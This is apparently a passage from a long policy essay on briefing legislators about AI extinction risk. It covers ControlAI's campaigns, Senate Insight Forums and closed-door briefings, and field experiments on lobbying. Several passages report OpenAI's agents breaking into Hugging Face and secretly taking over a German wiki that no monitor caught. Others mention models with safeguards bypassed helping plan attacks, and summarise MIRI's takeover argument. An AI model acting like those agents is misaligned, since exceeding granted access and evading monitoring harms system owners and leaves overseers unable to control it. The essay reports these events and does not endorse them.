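| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
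| Conservative Environment Network | 80 | 15 years | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI did well, but Zero Hour may have done just as well with fewer people. The People's Pledge signed up only MPs, and got nearly twice as many as ControlAI in less time. The totals also measure different levels of commitment. Joining a Conservative environmental network or adding a name to a parliamentary motion, as 412 MPs did for the Big Ask, is a smaller commitment than signing a statement about extinction.

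The paper's reply is that the other campaigns had easier subjects. Polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started. Hardly any legislator had discussed extinction from AI in 2024, which is a handicap. But a new subject also helps, because the parties haven't yet taken sides and an MP who signs is less likely to annoy the whips.

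The two people who compared ControlAI's campaign with others chose the comparators themselves, and both belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They picked well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder. The more serious problem is that they compare how quickly legislators signed rather than what happened next. A climate bill was in the Queen's Speech 18 months after Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, and a Climate Change Act followed two years later. Around the same point in ControlAI's campaign, in July 2026, a minister told the Lords that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation*, 2026), which is not the kind of bill the signatories wanted.

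### The debates in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that dealt with superintelligence, and ControlAI takes credit for both. In the first, on 8 January, a peer said that the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10–25% (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That was more alarming than Amodei's actual estimate, which was for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that people could survive. The transcript does not show who had briefed the peer.

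The other debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. One speaker, who claimed to be "no Luddite", congratulated ministers on a Meta-funded scheme and then warned of "huge risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). So the concern had spread beyond people who dislike the industry.

Five days later Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked the government when it expected superintelligence and how it would affect Britain. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, and that ministers would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, so as not to stifle innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). The government had held much the same position before the debates. In July Berger was leading a campaign through ControlAI for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security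 threat, according to Fortune (2026).

ControlAI wasn't the only group talking to legislators. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament (2025)). García Martínez also acknowledges outside causes, such as sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate.

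### The amendment on emergency powers

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to human life, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously weaken national security. The minister would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

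Eleven other MPs from three parties put their names to it. One was Desmond Swayne, who had asked the human rights committee's witnesses to rate their worry about superintelligence out of ten. So some of ControlAI's supporters did more than sign a statement.

The Commons had still not considered the amendment in early May. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained that the government had no power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model, which suggests that the amendment never became law. The proposal was still sensible, because a shutdown power is useful whether the danger comes from a rogue AI, a criminal using AI or an accidental failure. A minister who thinks extinction is far-fetched could therefore support the amendment.

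### The call for a ban

Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The draft on ControlAI's website, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also creates powers to monitor AI development.

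The bill's definition of superintelligence needs work. It covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities. A system that was brilliant at hacking government networks but poor at everything else might qualify, although few people would call it superintelligent. It is also unclear how a developer could tell in advance whether a model would meet the definition, which is probably why the bill also restricts precursors to superintelligence.

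Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign's original statement, which made a far milder request, had 93 signatories at Westminster in May, so the call for a ban attracted about three quarters as many.

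It is hard to say how many of the signatories signed because of the briefings. The letter came less than two months after the Hugging Face breach and in the same week as the warnings from Anthropic's staff, so parliamentarians had plenty of other reasons to sign. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham faced questions in the Commons about those warnings and about a report that Anthropic had kept its latest model from Britain's AI institute. ControlAI had a bill ready and published the letter itself, so its contribution to those documents is clearer than its effect on parliamentarians' views.

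The government had rejected the ban on the day Sobel presented it, before the letter appeared, but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, a Friday. Backbenchers' bills compete for time on a few Fridays a year, and those introduced the way Sobel's was get the lowest priority. The bill had not become law by early December.

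On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026), and urged countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). No British minister had sounded so close to ControlAI's position since its campaign began. However, the principle of human control doesn't prohibit anything yet. A lab that believed it would stay in control could accept it and keep building superintelligence.

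ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, but that was under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. By late November, Burnham also had the breach, the researchers' warnings and a critical committee report to consider. There is no direct evidence that the briefings changed his mind, though they may have helped by making the subject respectable among his MPs.

### The United States, Canada and Germany

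ControlAI has tried the same approach in three other countries. Canada is the best comparison because one person, Samuel Buteau, did nearly all the work there. Buteau, who used to work on AI safety in Yoshua Bengio's group, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (posted as Ishual, 2026) that he briefed over 135 legislators between July 2025 and November 2026, nearly a third of Canada's Parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the Canadian statement, released in June 2026. That is nearly 30 supporters per staff-year, about the same as in Britain.

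The Canadian results are decent evidence that the British results didn't depend on one gifted adviser or on something peculiar to Westminster. But Buteau had the advantage of being able to tell Canadians that dozens of British parliamentarians had already signed. Canada has also had the committee hearings with ControlAI's staff and allies.

In Congress, ControlAI mostly meets aides, who can pass on a warning but can't commit their bosses to a position. lgonza and the co-author report that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months. ControlAI's page on its American work lists over 100 members and staff briefed and 195,000 messages from constituents, but doesn't give a number of supporters in Congress. These figures measure the group's activity and don't show what legislators did in response.

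Sanders and Casar's bill is the American bill closest to ControlAI's aims. They unveiled the text on 23 September, and it includes prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Sanders had been discussing the subject with scientists since at least April, so he may not have needed much persuading.

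ControlAI's briefings in Germany are too recent to judge. The group had one staff member there in March 2026, when Andrea reported that the number of legislators it had briefed in Canada and Germany combined had risen from about 50 to more than 100 within two months. In August, its home page listed supporters in Britain and Canada but none in Germany.

### Education or lobbying?

Campaigners who hold these meetings brief a legislator and then ask for support for a campaign. Most people would call this lobbying, though ControlAI usually describes it as informing people. The strategy in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies, then inform everyone in the democratic process and "convince them to take a stance on these policies". lgonza and a co-author write in a table that ControlAI "lobbies directly", and PauseAI calls its own handbook for such meetings a *US Lobbying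 Guide*. Britain's official register of lobbyists can't settle whether these briefings are lobbying, because it covers consultants who approach ministers and top officials for clients. It leaves out campaigners who brief backbenchers, as well as companies' own staff.

ControlAI defends its briefings partly by arguing that nobody else will brief legislators on AI risk. Legislators and their staff have no time to look for research papers on the subject, and technology companies have far more lobbyists. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. This is a good reason for ControlAI to lobby, but the briefings are still lobbying rather than education.

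The request for a signature has a better justification. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" It would be odd to warn someone that humanity might die out and suggest no response. García Martínez also calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a legislator understands the issue and cares about it. It is good evidence that the legislator cares, or at least is willing to appear to, but poor evidence of understanding, since people often sign petitions they can't explain.

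Using signatures to judge briefings can also distort them. The guide recommends keeping about 80% of a successful pitch and experimenting with the rest. If campaigners keep whatever gets signatures, the pitch will become more persuasive but not necessarily more accurate. ControlAI deserves credit for keeping the word "extinction" when everyone advised against it. García Martínez also tells campaigners not to lie, not to change the message from party to party, and to admit when a question is outside their expertise.

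An honest campaigner can still leave out opposing arguments. The guide gives advisers reasonable replies to parliamentarians who say that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, or that chief executives exaggerate the risk to attract investors. But an expert who expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time would raise harder objections, and that expert isn't at the briefing. Legislators can still take the meeting, and can partly make up for this by waiting a week before they sign anything and asking ControlAI to name the best-informed person who disagrees with it.

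## What happens when legislators meet labs and scientists behind closed doors?

A campaigner who briefs one legislator at a time decides which objections the legislator hears. In a private group session, the organiser can invite people who disagree with each other and let legislators watch them argue. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, tried this in 2023.

### The Insight Forums

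*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Schumer thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. He formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators began that summer with three briefings for their colleagues, the last of which was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. There, Pentagon officials discussed how the United States uses AI to keep its military edge and how rivals such as China use it. Most senators came out confident about America's position, Elkind reported in *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of 'existential' threat*, where the threat in the headline is China.

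Nine closed "Insight Forums" followed between September and December. The four senators moderated, and any other senator and relevant staff could attend, but journalists and the public could not. The group later published the guest lists and many of the guests' written statements. Outsiders can therefore read what guests planned to tell the senators, but not the exchanges between guests that the forums were meant to produce.

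Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests over the nine forums and wrote that the first consisted only of powerful technology executives. But according to the working group's own list, 15 of the 31 guests at the first forum worked for technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, and six came from unions or civil rights groups. Only one of the 31, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, is listed with a university post, so a senator who wanted an independent scientist to contradict Altman about how AI works would have had very little choice.

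People complained about the first forum's guest list and closed doors before it began. Fortune (2023) reported that Hawley, who was running public hearings with Blumenthal at the time, called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that some senators, experts and guests also had reservations, including Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who posted that the list might not be the "most representative and inclusive".

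Mike Capps, a co-founder of the AI company Howso, made the best case for keeping the public out. He attended the seventh forum, on transparency and copyright, and told Lazzaro that the senators asked strong, well-informed questions and that none of them was trying to get a partisan clip on television. About 80 congressional staff took notes. The only arguments he saw were between guests. This is one guest's account of one session, on subjects where the parties had mostly not taken sides. But Young, who had co-hosted six forums by then, also said he had expected more disagreement about what the government should do.

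### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests were probably the best-balanced panel Congress has assembled on existential risk. Bengio, Russell and the head of MIRI were there to warn about it. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a senior scientist. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, could speak for people who think such fears are exaggerated. Public hearings on extinction have lacked that range of views, so the public would have learned most from this session, but it was closed to them.

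Most senators missed it too. Besides the four hosts, only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla attended any part of it, according to Miller, although staff filled the room. Five other senators came to the forum on national security the same day. Its guests were mostly from technology and defence companies, and many asked the government to spend more on AI.

In MIRI's unusually blunt *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that "the most likely outcome" of building AI smarter than humans, before anyone knows how to control its goals, is human extinction. He reasoned that when researchers automate a mental task such as chess, AI soon becomes much better at it than any person. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. Humans have driven many species extinct without hating them, because human goals conflicted with theirs, and a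 smarter AI could do the same to humans. Preventing this would require giving AI the same goals as people, and that would require understanding how AI works inside, which nobody does.

The chess example favors the argument, because a chess program can play millions of games against itself and find out at once who won. A program learning to run a country or a laboratory gets much slower and vaguer feedback. The argument also shows only that nobody can guarantee what goals a very capable AI will have. To conclude that extinction is the most likely outcome, a senator would also have to accept that most of the goals an AI might acquire would be deadly to people, and the five-page statement doesn't argue for this in any detail. Bourgon did say plainly that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat.

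Bourgon's proposals were more specific than the argument. He wanted a new federal office that could license frontier AI, a registry of the location and ownership of advanced AI chips, and an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would keep frontier chips in a small number of monitored data centres, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He had also spotted a gap in President Biden's executive order on AI, which was then a month old. The order required developers to report the results of their safety tests but didn't clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. A senator could have acted on this point without believing anything else in the statement.

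Schumer opened the discussion by giving every guest at most thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that AGI would end in disaster or turn out well. The head of MIRI gave a p(doom) in double digits but saw little use in settling on an exact number. Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk to other hypothetical ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depends on what people decide to do and shouldn't be forecast like the weather.

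Afterwards Russell told Miller that several guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. This is a serious accusation, and nobody outside the room can check it. Six of the 17 guests worked for or invested in AI or robotics companies. Two of the six were scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their answers would be particularly interesting because both companies' chief executives had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. If Schumer had asked the same question at a hearing, anyone could look up the answers.

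Russell also said that people are entitled to doubt the risk only if they know how to solve the control problem, and that nobody in the room claimed to. That standard is too strict, because someone who doesn't know how to control AI could still reasonably doubt that it will ever have the abilities or the goals to take control. But it is a fair challenge to a guest who expects AGI within a few years and still puts the risk at zero, and Miller reports that many of the guests expected AGI very soon.

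The guests also discussed whether companies were spreading alarm to get rules that would keep out competitors. Several told Miller that the group quickly dismissed this idea. A transcript would show whether anyone argued against it or the group just moved on.

### What came out of the forums

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap for AI policy, which summarizes the eighth forum in one paragraph. Participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophic and existential risks, and they agreed on the need for more research, including standard ways to measure risk. The paragraph names nobody and leaves out Schumer's question about probabilities. Journalists who called the guests afterwards reported more about the session.

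The roadmap's recommendations on risk are cautious. It encourages companies to test their systems and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. It asks Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to define AGI and estimate how likely and how dangerous it is. It does not mention licences or a chip registry, though the group wanted committees to look into security mechanisms built into chips. The chapter on promoting innovation is more than twice as long as the one on safeguarding against risk. It urges Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI innovation to $32 billion a year, a target that every guest at the second forum had supported.

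By contrast, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing for powerful models less than four months after their first public hearing. The comparison is a little unfair, because two senators can agree on a bold idea much more easily than four can find common ground among 165 guests. But because the working group looked for consensus, it was bound to end up with spending and further study, which almost nobody in AI opposes.

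Schumer set up the forums because he thought committee hearings were not enough. Before the first forum, Axios (2023) predicted that any substantive work would happen in the committees. Three months later, after the last forum, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in, and the senators handed the subject back to them. The senators and staff who attended may still have learned a good deal, but nobody tested what they had learned.

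### A roundtable and a demonstration

The House Oversight roundtable of 16 April 2026 was quieter, but not secret. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story that Rep. Dave Min's office posted, quotes many of the speakers. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, answered "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, warned that America could lose its lead if Congress neglected national security.

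Members also worried about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just restricted to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to act before "the house is on fire". Others asked about deepfake pornography, the war with Iran and how to attract AI firms to their districts.

With a reporter listening, Crane asked the sort of question a politician might hesitate to ask on television, and Frost was equally frank about his own institution. This suggests that legislators can speak openly when few people are watching, even with a reporter present. Congress was also debating surveillance powers and a war that day, so a session on AI was unlikely to lead the news.

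Six days later, researchers showed House members how frontier models with their safeguards bypassed could help a person plan violent attacks. Aesop Academy, an AI education site, reports that the House Homeland Security Committee and a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism research centre hosted the closed-door session and invited every member of the House.

The members talked to reporters as soon as they came out. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and wanted guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools, and said that Congress was "light years behind". Few private sessions on AI have affected attendees so visibly.

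A demonstration like this can mislead, though. It shows that a model will answer a dangerous question, but not how much the answer would help someone who already has a search engine. How much a ban or a safeguard would achieve depends on that added help. This demonstration also dealt only with misuse, so it taught members nothing about whether an AI might escape its developers' control. The attacks in question would at worst have been catastrophic, not existential. The researchers could have made the session more useful by giving members the results of a trial comparing people with and without AI help.

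### When companies do the briefing

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to House Homeland Security Committee staff in the same week. They discussed their new models, which can hack, the danger to critical infrastructure such as power and water, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly held such briefings. The committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, was also holding a series of private roundtables with AI executives, and said such contacts helped ensure Congress was "asking the right questions".

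Staff need to hear about a model like Mythos Preview from the people who built it, and a private briefing makes sense when the details could help a hacker. The two companies spoke separately, so staff could compare their accounts. But each company decides what to include in its briefing. It can describe an impressive defence against hackers and leave out a test that went badly, and staff who have never seen the results won't know what to ask for.

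Companies also can't brief legislators on what they haven't noticed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught them, and two outside researchers found out by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. OpenAI couldn't have told Congress about the wiki during those two months, however candid it was.

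Altman's visit to Washington on 29 July shows another problem with such meetings. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman met senators including the Republicans Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted and the Democrat Raphael Warnock, mainly to talk about OpenAI's next models. He told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit", according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had invited Altman and Jensen Huang to separate talks that week. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026) reported that Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

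Senators who met with Altman apparently spent most of their time on products that OpenAI hadn't released yet. They may have had good reason, since Altman said that other meetings were dealing with the breach. Less than two weeks after his visit, House Democrats asked 23 written questions about it. Altman later declined to testify at Hawley's hearing, and OpenAI pointed to its dozens of meetings with members of Congress. If a chief executive can offer private meetings as a substitute for public testimony, each senator who accepts a meeting makes it a little harder for a committee to insist on testimony.

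Private meetings with industry don't always reassure legislators. Sanders met technology leaders in California in February 2026 and said afterwards that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*. He was already a critic of the industry, so he may have been worried beforehand. He didn't say which leaders he had met, so voters can't tell who alarmed him or why.

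### Sanders's briefing of September 2026

Sanders chose the speakers for an hour-long private briefing of senators from both parties on 16 September. In his letter inviting them the week before, he wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI and cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

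Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. The Next Web described the speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. They had no known financial stake, but Tegmark's Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and he had already appeared on Sanders's public panel in April. The most novel speaker was Cotra, who could tell senators what OpenAI's agents had done but had not helped build them.

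Leaving the companies out of one briefing did little harm because they often brief Congress themselves. The bigger mistake was leaving out everyone who doubts the risk, as Sanders had also done in April. A senator who later heard Atkinson say that AI wouldn't kill anyone would not have known how Hinton might reply.

Afterwards Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and called for an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves new medicines (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). But he is a poor judge of how well his own talk went. The best evidence that the briefing worked would be senators who changed their position after it, and there is no clear example.

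Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence thirteen days before the session, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, so the session can't have produced it. He may have hoped to recruit supporters for the bill. That is a normal reason to hold a briefing, but it would make the event less like a seminar and more like ControlAI's meetings.

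### Does privacy make people more candid?

Legislators probably ask better questions without cameras. Capps saw this at the seventh forum, and the roundtable suggests the same. It is much harder to tell whether companies give better answers. If OpenAI admitted something embarrassing to committee staff in April, the public wouldn't know, so the lack of known examples proves little.

The most important disclosures known to the public mostly came from outside private briefings. William Saunders testified openly about OpenAI's weak security, METR published its investigation of the July breach, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. So there is no good evidence yet that companies tell Congress more in private than others have disclosed publicly.

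Hawley made the opposite case when he opened his investigation of OpenAI. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he wrote that "the American people deserve to know the details" of the Hugging Face breach and of other incidents in which models had gone rogue. This is a strong argument because the risk of extinction falls on the public as well as on Congress. Publication also lets more people check the evidence. Any security expert could look for mistakes in METR's published findings on the breach, but only the few people with a clearance who attend a classified briefing can check what they are told.

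Organisers can keep some of the benefits of both public and private sessions. Those who ran the Insight Forums published names and written statements, which is more than most private sessions disclose. They could also have kept cameras out but released a transcript a month later, with sensitive passages removed. Guests who know that a transcript will come out may be a bit more guarded, but it wouldn't give senators a clip for the evening news.

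### Dangerous information

Some information should stay behind closed doors. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or explain their methods because criminals and foreign governments could use either. A public hearing on how the attacks work would be reckless for the same reason.

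But legislators can discuss the weaknesses in public without knowing how to exploit them, and leave those details for a classified session. They need to know how urgent the problem is, which public services depend on the affected systems and how quickly the government can replace them. At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei similarly warned senators about biological weapons without saying which steps AI could already fill in.

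The public then has to trust that the conclusion follows from evidence it can't see, so somebody without a commercial interest should check it. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the cryptography discovery was new and valid. Congress could ask for a similar check whenever a lab briefs it on a secret result, by having a government tester or an outside expert with a security clearance in the room.

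Secrecy could eventually cover the models themselves. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group suggested in its roadmap that committees work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy does with nuclear weapons information. Classification might be right for a model that can design a new pathogen, but it would also stop most independent scientists from studying the model and leave Congress more dependent on the company that made it.

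However, very little of the case for or against existential risk from AI is currently secret. MIRI's statement to the senators is on Schumer's website, and much of the research on AI deceiving its developers is public. Organisers therefore need a better reason than security to hold a private discussion of whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Who is left outside

The organiser of a private session also decides which legislators may attend. At the end of November 2026, House Republicans arranged a closed briefing with Huang, whom Nvidia had just reinstated as chief executive, and left out the House Intelligence Committee. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, had wanted to attend, and said its regular intelligence briefings put it in the best position to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence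 Committee out*).

Democrats were furious and said they had no part in the decision. Republicans had not excluded them as a party, since the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China were invited and both have Democratic members. But the briefing lacked the legislators most likely to notice if an answer didn't match the intelligence. The Insight Forums avoided this problem by inviting every senator and having two hosts from each party, although few senators attended the session on doomsday scenarios.

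The Democrats take over the House in January and will then decide who gets into closed meetings. Himes called the meetings with Huang "transcribed interviews", so colleagues who missed them may eventually be able to read what was said.

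## What does research show about whether information changes lawmakers' decisions?

Congress's AI hearings, Schumer's Insight Forums and ControlAI's briefings had no comparison group, so nobody can say how the legislators would have acted without them. Political scientists have dealt with this problem when studying more ordinary subjects, such as scholarships for trainee officers and reminder letters to taxpayers. Their best tool is the field experiment, in which researchers randomly choose which lawmakers receive information, then compare how those lawmakers and the others act.

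### An intern with sixteen bills

The experiment most like a private briefing took place in the lower house of an unnamed American state legislature (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). While working there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs, Zelizer offered 76 of the 99 members a one-to-one briefing on bills to help veterans. All 76 accepted.

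The study covered sixteen bills. Zelizer picked four at random for each legislator and talked them through a short research report on each bill, explaining the problem, the proposed change and its cost. One bill would have stopped officer-training courses from using up students' entitlement to a public scholarship, at a cost of over $200,000 a year. He told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss who supported them. He then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support, so he could compare the four bills they had been briefed on with the other twelve.

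Legislators cosponsored a bill in 74 of 912 cases (8.1%) without a briefing and in 41 of 304 cases (13.5%) with one. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5 percentage points.

At that rate, it takes about 20 bill briefings to get one extra cosponsor. Each meeting covered four bills, so five meetings produced one extra cosponsor on one bill, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 meetings. All 76 meetings produced about 15 extra cosponsors, or roughly one per bill. If the effect were the same for an AI bill, briefing all 100 US senators on it would add about five cosponsors. That would help a bill with few supporters, especially if the five came from both parties, but five is a small share of the 60 votes that most bills need.

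Briefings reduced support for one of the sixteen bills. The bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of it. The sponsor later corrected the error, and 78% of the legislators who had not been briefed on the bill cosponsored it. Those who had been briefed were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, apparently because the warning still influenced them after the correction. This is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out afterwards, so it is weak evidence about warnings in general. Including it in the average also makes the favourable briefings look less effective than they were. Zelizer's figures imply that on the other fifteen bills, a briefing raised the rate of cosponsorship from about 3.6% to 9.9%.

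Most of the legislators who changed their behaviour were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Legislators who had done so at an average rate were about twice as likely to sign after a briefing as without one (10.7% against 5.1%), while briefings had little effect on those who rarely backed the sponsor. The briefings widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else. This pattern is less certain than the main result because it was weaker when Zelizer used records from before the experiment.

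Information also spread between colleagues. Across this experiment and a repeat the following year, Zelizer found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed changed their positions nearly 80% as much as if he had briefed them directly. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators ask their colleagues when they have to vote.

In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly chosen bills as a group. Support for those bills rose, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Legislators are normally less likely to support a bill from the other party, even when they and its sponsor have similar views, and the discussions nearly eliminated this difference. The estimates are less precise than those for one-to-one briefings, and the members were talking to each other rather than to scientists.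 Still, the result is a good argument for briefing legislators from different parties together.

The same legislature once had a joint committee on veterans' affairs. In the committee's last term, the median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills. After the legislature abolished the committee in a wider reorganisation, the figure fell to 4.7%, with no similar fall for bills on other subjects. Members may have lost their main source of information about veterans, but the abolition wasn't random, so some other change could explain the drop.

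### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Zelizer gave his briefings as a neutral member of staff. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether the same facts would be as effective coming from an advocate. In the same legislature, they randomly assigned some members to be briefed by a caucus staffer and others by a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans. The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points after adjustment. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, although he knew the legislature well and met 22 of his 24 legislators in person.

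The three researchers also ran three experiments in a northeastern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed research to legislators and asked them to tweet their support for student aid or building grants. Each experiment covered about 200 legislators. The research made no detectable difference, and in the last experiment nobody tweeted.

This raises doubts about ControlAI's briefings, because its advisers resemble the campaigner more than the staffer. Nearly half of the British legislators it met who weren't already supporters went on to sign its statement, a far higher rate than in any of these experiments. But the veterans' campaigner could also have pointed to legislators who cosponsored a bill after meeting him, and only the comparison group showed that just as many would have done so without the meeting.

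Advocates may still have influence, though. Twenty-four legislators is a small group, and an email asking for a tweet is a weak form of lobbying. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding what to work on and how to write it. ControlAI has worked at that stage too, drafting a bill and contributing to an amendment.

In an experiment by Christian Grose and others, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by lobbying their staff over dinner, but not by lobbying the staff in the capitol building. This suggests that socializing with the lobbyists mattered more than the information they provided.

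Voters may matter more than either. In a field experiment in Michigan, contact from constituents about a bill made state legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The comparison with Zelizer's 5 points is rough, since the bills, states and measures of support all differed. But the Michigan result suggests that a public hearing could change votes by alarming viewers enough to contact their legislators, even if the committee members learned nothing.

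### Matching Congress with researchers

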